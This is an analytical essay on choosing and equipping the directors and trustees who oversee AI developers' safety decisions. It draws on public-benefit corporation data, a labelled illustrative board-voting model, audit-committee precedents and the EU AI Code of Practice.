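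These laws define the benefit director mainly by independence. Maine lets a company add qualifications in its articles or bylaws, so a company could require experience with the public benefit or a record of defending it, but the state requires neither. Shareholders elect and remove the benefit director like any other director, so a director who writes an unfavourable statement may soon lose the seat.

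The yearly statement is probably more useful than the seat. It requires a named person to say publicly either that the company kept its promise or how it failed to. After a few years, the statements form a record of the person's dissent or silence, which appointing bodies find hard to obtain.

Delaware law does not provide for a benefit director. It requires a PBC only to report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. All 19 listed PBCs that Dammann identified up to the end of 2023 were incorporated in Delaware, so none had to appoint the benefit director that Maine requires of public companies. Anthropic plans to do more than Delaware requires by publishing its public benefit report every year, and the first report ends with a commentary from the Trust. The commentary resembles a benefit director's statement, but no law requires the trustees to say whether the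 company met its purpose.

### Boards of listed public benefit corporations

If PBCs chose directors for their commitment, their boards might differ from other boards. Dammann compared 17 of the 19 PBCs with ordinary Delaware companies that had similar assets and had been listed for the same number of years.

| Average | PBCs | Ordinary companies |
|---|---|---|
| Directors on the board | 9.8 | 9.3 |
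| Age of directors | 60.2 | 59.7 |
| Charter provisions that shield the board from shareholders (out of 6) | 5.06 | 5.00 |
| Environmental, social and governance score | 0.30 | 0.34 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Dammann calls the PBCs' directors "remarkably similar" to those of other companies. The PBCs did pay lower dividends and carry less debt, which could mean they were less focused on shareholders. But Dammann did not match companies by industry, and young technology companies often pay no dividends, whatever their purpose.

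The similarity is weak evidence about directors' commitment, because people of the same age can differ in how much they care about a company's mission. The sample is also small, and only nine of the PBCs had an environmental, social and governance score.

A listed PBC can become an ordinary company if a simple majority of its shares approves, unless its charter requires more. Dammann found that only four of the 19 companies' charters required a larger majority to give up PBC status or change the public benefit. Of the other 15, 13 required a larger majority to change other parts of the charter, so their founders and lawyers knew how to protect the mission this way but did not. Nine of the 19 companies had shares with unequal voting rights, which can help founders protect a mission if they still believe in it.

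American securities rules require every listed company to tell shareholders, in the proxy statement sent before a vote, what experience or skills led the board to nominate each director. This applies to listed public benefit corporations such as Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva Systems, and will apply to Anthropic. A company can comply by listing a nominee's experience in finance, software and management, without explaining why it expects that person to defend the public benefit.

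Dammann did not test how the boards behaved when the public benefit became expensive. His example of a company abandoning its social aims is Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, which was never a PBC. Etsy went public in 2015 with a certificate of good social and environmental performance from B Lab. Two years later, under pressure from investors, the board replaced the chief executive and the company cut jobs. Etsy would have had to become a PBC to keep the certificate, but it let the certificate lapse instead.

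Etsy's directors owed their duty to shareholders, so they broke no legal promise, and the board of a public benefit corporation might have resisted for longer. But B Lab's certification covered only what Etsy had already done. An appointing body that relies on a candidate's past has the same problem, because the candidate may never have faced investors with this much money at stake.

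## Combining the qualifications on one board

Few people who have given up money for a public purpose have also run a bank's risk department or trained a large AI model. Whoever appoints mission guardians therefore has to spread the five qualifications over several seats, and decide which ones a single member can supply for the whole board and which ones most members need.

### A model with seven seats

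The following model is only an illustration, and all its inputs are invented. A company is about to release a dangerous AI model, and its board has seven members. The board stops the release if at least one member spots the danger and at least four are willing to act:

*P* = [1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)…(1 − *d*₇)] × P(at least 4 of 7 willing),

where each *d* is one member's chance of spotting the danger. Technical knowledge and risk expertise raise the first factor. Independence and commitment to the mission raise the second.

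If seven independent generalists each have a 10% chance of spotting the danger and a 60% chance of being willing to act, the chance that all seven miss it is 0.9^7, or 48%, so at least one spots it 52% of the time. At least four are willing to act 71% of the time. Both happen, and the board stops the release, in about 37% of cases. In the table, experts have a 60% chance of spotting the danger, and insiders have only a 30% chance of being willing to act.

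| Board | Someone spots the danger | Majority willing | Release stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven generalists | 52% | 71% | 37% |
| One independent expert, six generalists | 79% | 71% | 56% |
| Two independent experts, five generalists | 91% | 71% | 64% |
| Three independent experts, four generalists | 96% | 71% | 68% |
| Two expert insiders, five generalists | 91% | 53% | 48% |
| Seven expert insiders | Over 99% | 13% | 13% |

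The first expert adds 19 percentage points, the second eight and the third four. No number of experts could raise the total above 71%, because the board would lack a willing majority in the other 29% of cases.

A board of seven expert insiders almost always sees the danger and usually releases the model anyway. Majority voting exaggerates whatever the members are inclined to do, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in his 1785 work on juries. If each member has a 60% chance of being willing to stop the release, the chance that a majority is willing is 71%. If each has a 30% chance, it is 13%. Small changes in willingness therefore matter. If each member's chance of being willing fell from 60% to 50% on the board with two independent experts, the chance of stopping the release would drop from 64% to 45%, which is lower than the chance with one expert on a more willing board.

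Two expert insiders are still better than no experts, at 48% against 37%. If an appointing body can find only experts with conflicts of interest, it should probably seat a couple of them among independent colleagues. This assumes that these experts report what they see even when they would vote for release. People with shares at stake may find that hard, or may not look very closely.

If instead three of the seven members would never vote to stop a release, the other four would have to be unanimous. Even with two experts on the board, the chance of stopping the release would be about 12%. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, so all four would have to agree if the other three opposed a delay. But those three might well support a delay, and executives can postpone a model without a board vote.

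The basic model also treats each member's judgement as independent. If two experts trained together and always notice or miss the same things, the chance is 54%, slightly lower than with a single expert, because the second takes a generalist's seat and adds nothing. An AI researcher and an accident investigator would probably overlap less in what they miss than two AI researchers from the same laboratory.

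False alarms are another omission. Suppose generalists wrongly see danger in 5% of safe releases and experts in 2%. The board with two experts would then stop 18% of safe releases. If two in every hundred releases are dangerous, the board would stop one or both of them and about 18 safe ones, so only one stop in fifteen would be justified. Directors with that record would soon lose the confidence of staff and perhaps of one another. A false alarm does less harm when it leads to a short delay for more tests than when it cancels a release, and most of the known interventions by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) were requests for more data.

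### When colleagues doubt the expert

The model also assumes that everyone believes an expert who reports a danger. If colleagues believe an expert only some of the time, the expert's 60% shrinks in proportion.

| Chance that colleagues believe an expert | One expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 64% |
| 75% | 50% | 58% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 25% | 39% | 41% |

A board does better with one expert it believes than with two it only half believes. The table treats the two experts' credibility as separate, but two experts who agree may be more convincing than either alone. If colleagues believed a single warning half the time and a joint warning 90% of the time, the chance would rise from 50% to 53%. The gain is small because there is only a 36% chance that both experts spot the danger.

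Psychologists have found that groups make poor use of specialised knowledge that only some members have. In a "hidden profile" experiment, each member of a group receives some facts that the others lack, and the group can reach the right answer only by combining them. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies. Groups spent most of their discussion on facts that everybody already had, and they were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had the full set. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) found that groups shared more of their separate knowledge when everyone knew who was the expert on what. A chair can apply this finding by naming one director to report on evaluations and hearing that report before the general discussion.

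A second expert may help most by making the first more willing to voice doubts. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked students to compare the lengths of lines after several actors gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with the actors in about 37% of their answers. When one actor answered correctly, the students made a quarter as many errors. Directors have more at stake and more status than Asch's students, but an AI researcher who questions a safety test in front of six confident colleagues is in a similar position.

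### The financial expert on the audit committee

American law encourages companies to put a financial expert on the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees their accounts. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a listed company to disclose whether the committee has at least one such expert and, if not, to explain why. Regulation YY is stricter, because it requires large banks to have a risk expert.

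The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the detailed definition. The expert must understand accounting principles, internal controls and the work of an audit committee, and be able to judge how the company applies those principles to estimates and reserves. The expert must also have prepared, audited, analysed or evaluated comparable accounts, or supervised people who did. The SEC first proposed a narrow definition built around accounting experience, but companies objected that too few people would qualify. The supervision option in the final version made many more people eligible, because a chief executive who had supervised a finance chief could count.

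DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) tested both definitions in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* They measured how share prices moved in the three days around each of 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees. Prices rose when the new member had accounting expertise and did not react when the member was a financial expert only in the broader sense. The rise was concentrated in companies whose governance was already fairly strong.

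The last result fits the seven-seat model, where expertise multiplies the board's willingness to act and so adds little on a board that rarely acts. But share prices measure investors' expectations rather than the quality of the accounts. Dhaliwal, Naiker and Navissi (2010) later examined the accounts themselves and found the highest quality where audit committees combined accounting and finance experts, which is some evidence for mixing specialists.

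Enron's audit committee would have passed the test of financial expertise that the company's collapse inspired. Its chair, Robert Jaedicke, was an accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school. According to a Senate subcommittee's 2002 report on the board, the auditors told the committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk, and no director asked for a second opinion. Committee meetings generally lasted an hour or two.

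If a regulator created a similar seat for AI safety, companies would have the same reason to ask for a broad definition. A rule that accepted "experience of overseeing technology" would admit the founder of almost any software company. A narrower rule could require a candidate to have designed, run or formally reviewed tests of whether an AI system is dangerous. Employees of AI companies, government testers and some academics would qualify, though the pool would still be small. The accounting evidence favours the narrower rule, at least where the rest of the board is sound.

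### Who fills the seats

Anthropic's sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of the company's board, according to Zinner's (2026) summary of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. Four trustees are in office and one seat is vacant, so filling it will take three votes.

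The main advantage of self-election is that investors have no vote in it. The trustees also know from their own work which skills they lack. Anthropic tells investors that the Trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but the four sitting trustees come from other fields, so trustees who followed that description would look for an AI safety researcher to fill the vacancy. The disadvantage is that nobody outside can correct the trustees if they recruit from another field instead, and without a term limit, one set of preferences could decide appointments for decades. Carlsberg's trustees have much less control over their succession because a learned academy elects them.

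The company's influence over the choice may have changed. In 2023 Morley and colleagues wrote that trustees had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Zinner's summary of the prospectus mentions only giving notice. If notice has replaced consultation, trustees no longer have to hear the company's opinion of a candidate, although the committee can still offer one.

Frazier pointed out that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could help or harm the Trust. The effect could last, because the first trustees chose their successors, who chose others. The Trust has since moved away from trustees with backgrounds in AI safety and philanthropy, which suggests that the early preference for those backgrounds did not last. Outsiders can't tell whether early attitudes towards the company have persisted.

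The founders' control of the other three board seats gives managers a large say in choosing the board that supervises them, but it also limits the influence of investors with a commercial interest in the next model. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, and neither stake carries a vote on general matters. KSL reports that after most of the founders have left and the special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms protect a board from a sudden takeover, but they could also delay replacing directors whose technical knowledge is out of date.

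Outsiders could not read the Trust's rules until October 2026. Keeping such an agreement private lets a company revise an experimental structure without a public argument over every draft, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether trustees have promised anyone a say in their appointments. Early in October, loops called for publication. Anthropic then filed both the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its stock market registration, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anyone can now compare an appointment with the written procedure, although few people have the right to enforce it.

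The exemption that Anthropic uses for its nominating committee comes from Nasdaq's rules on controlled companies, in which one person, group or organisation holds more than half of the votes for directors. These companies must have an independent audit committee, but they do not need a majority of independent directors, or independent directors to oversee nominations and executive pay. The usual reason for the exemption is that a majority owner has enough money at stake to watch the managers. That reason does not apply to Anthropic, because its controlling holder is the Trust, whose trustees have no money at stake by design.

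Daniela Amodei, who sits on the nominating committee, is Anthropic's president and, according to the October filing, chairs its board. The case for her seat on the committee is that she knows which skills the company needs and that the Trust picks most of the directors anyway. But the committee also receives the notice of new trustees, so she learns in advance who may join the Trust, which elects most of the directors who supervise her. Anthropic could give up the exemption and have an independent committee that asks Amodei for her views.

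The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their fellow directors and the company's directors. No attorney general approves the candidates, although the 2025 agreements with California and Delaware set conditions for a few seats. Officials can enforce such conditions without knowing anything about AI, and elected officials can't reward political allies with directorships. But meeting the conditions shows almost nothing about whether a candidate would be a good director.

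Notifying an attorney general of each candidate, as the Hershey Trust does in Pennsylvania, would help fill that gap, but it would also give a politician some influence over a company that politicians may want to please or punish. Even the present conditions may not last. The legal scholar Fortune interviewed said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should the company's structure make it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

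### Time, staff and information

Even a well-chosen expert is unlikely to find the fault in a 200-page safety report that arrives the evening before a release. In the seven-seat model, halving both experts' chance of spotting the danger lowers the board's chance of stopping the release from 64% to 50%, the same drop as if their colleagues believed them only half the time.

Bank supervisors treat a director's time as measurable. European law limits a director of a significant bank to one executive post and two outside directorships, or to four outside directorships. David Walker's 2009 review of British banks, which the government commissioned after the financial crisis, recommended that outside directors of a major bank give it 30 to 36 days a year. A director who gave 33 days to an AI developer with eleven releases a year would have three days for each release, leaving none for budgets,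 pay or choosing a chief executive. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many days its safety committee works.

Staff can help directors do more in those days. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, recommends a team that continuously checks the company's risk management, reports directly to the board and is independent of senior management. It could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that the team would add cost and friction, that there is little empirical evidence for its benefits, and that its value depends on whether its members are able and willing to find fault. Outside evaluators do some of the same work at both companies, but they come for particular projects, while an internal team would still be there for the next model.

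Directors also need notice of decisions early enough to change them. Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance of certain actions. From the charter in force before the listing, loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares, neither of which is an ordinary release. The Trust and the board must also approve risk reports that rely heavily on the argument about rivals' models, but Anthropic could meet that requirement with a vote the day before launch. A fixed period of, say, three weeks between delivering a risk report and voting on it would give a part-time director a realistic chance to consult an expert and send back questions. It would sometimes delay a harmless product, and the company would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

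Advance notice does little good if managers can proceed while the board is still asking questions. Sharma recommends that boards specify who can pause a release, what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work resumes and who may override the pause. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to give written reasons before the release, and unauthorised overrides would have clear consequences. These rules resemble banks' rules for risk limits. They would help an expert most on a hesitant board, because the chair could no longer drop a question by moving on to the next item.

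### Proposals for AI boards and the EU's code

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss many of the same choices in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They use "ethics board" to mean a body that a company sets up to reduce risks from its AI, and it need not be the board of directors. They organise the design around five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. A design can therefore fail for reasons other than membership.

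Two earlier boards ran into different problems. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after thousands of employees objected to one of its members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 a majority of its members advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. The company announced plans for such drones anyway, and nine members resigned. Better candidates might have saved Google's council, but Axon's board was already well qualified and lacked the power to stop the company.

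Specialists broadly support giving the job to a committee of directors. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 of the 92 they contacted replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 practices in the survey, including a permanent risk committee on the board. Because they agreed with every practice, the results give little indication of which ones matter most. The statement about the committee also did not specify who should be on it.

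The European Union has made a similar request of the companies themselves. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, signatories should make a board committee or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing systemic risks, meaning severe harms that could spread widely through society. An executive such as a chief risk officer should support and monitor the management of those risks and must not also run the activities that create them, such as research and development. Someone else, typically the head of internal audit, should give the overseers assurance that the system works.

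Under the code, companies should also provide enough people, money, computing power and access to information for this work, and let staff challenge decisions about risk. It covers staff and information better than OpenAI's agreement with California does, but it sets no rules on what the members of the overseeing committee should know or what ties they may have. In the model's terms, a committee of seven generalists would comply, and so would a board committee of seven insiders.

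The EU could borrow from Sarbanes–Oxley without forcing anyone onto a board. It could ask each signatory to disclose whether its committee includes someone who has designed or reviewed tests of dangerous AI and, if not, to explain why. OpenAI could name Kolter and Christiano. Anthropic, whose committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, would have to explain why it has no such member or add a third member with that experience.
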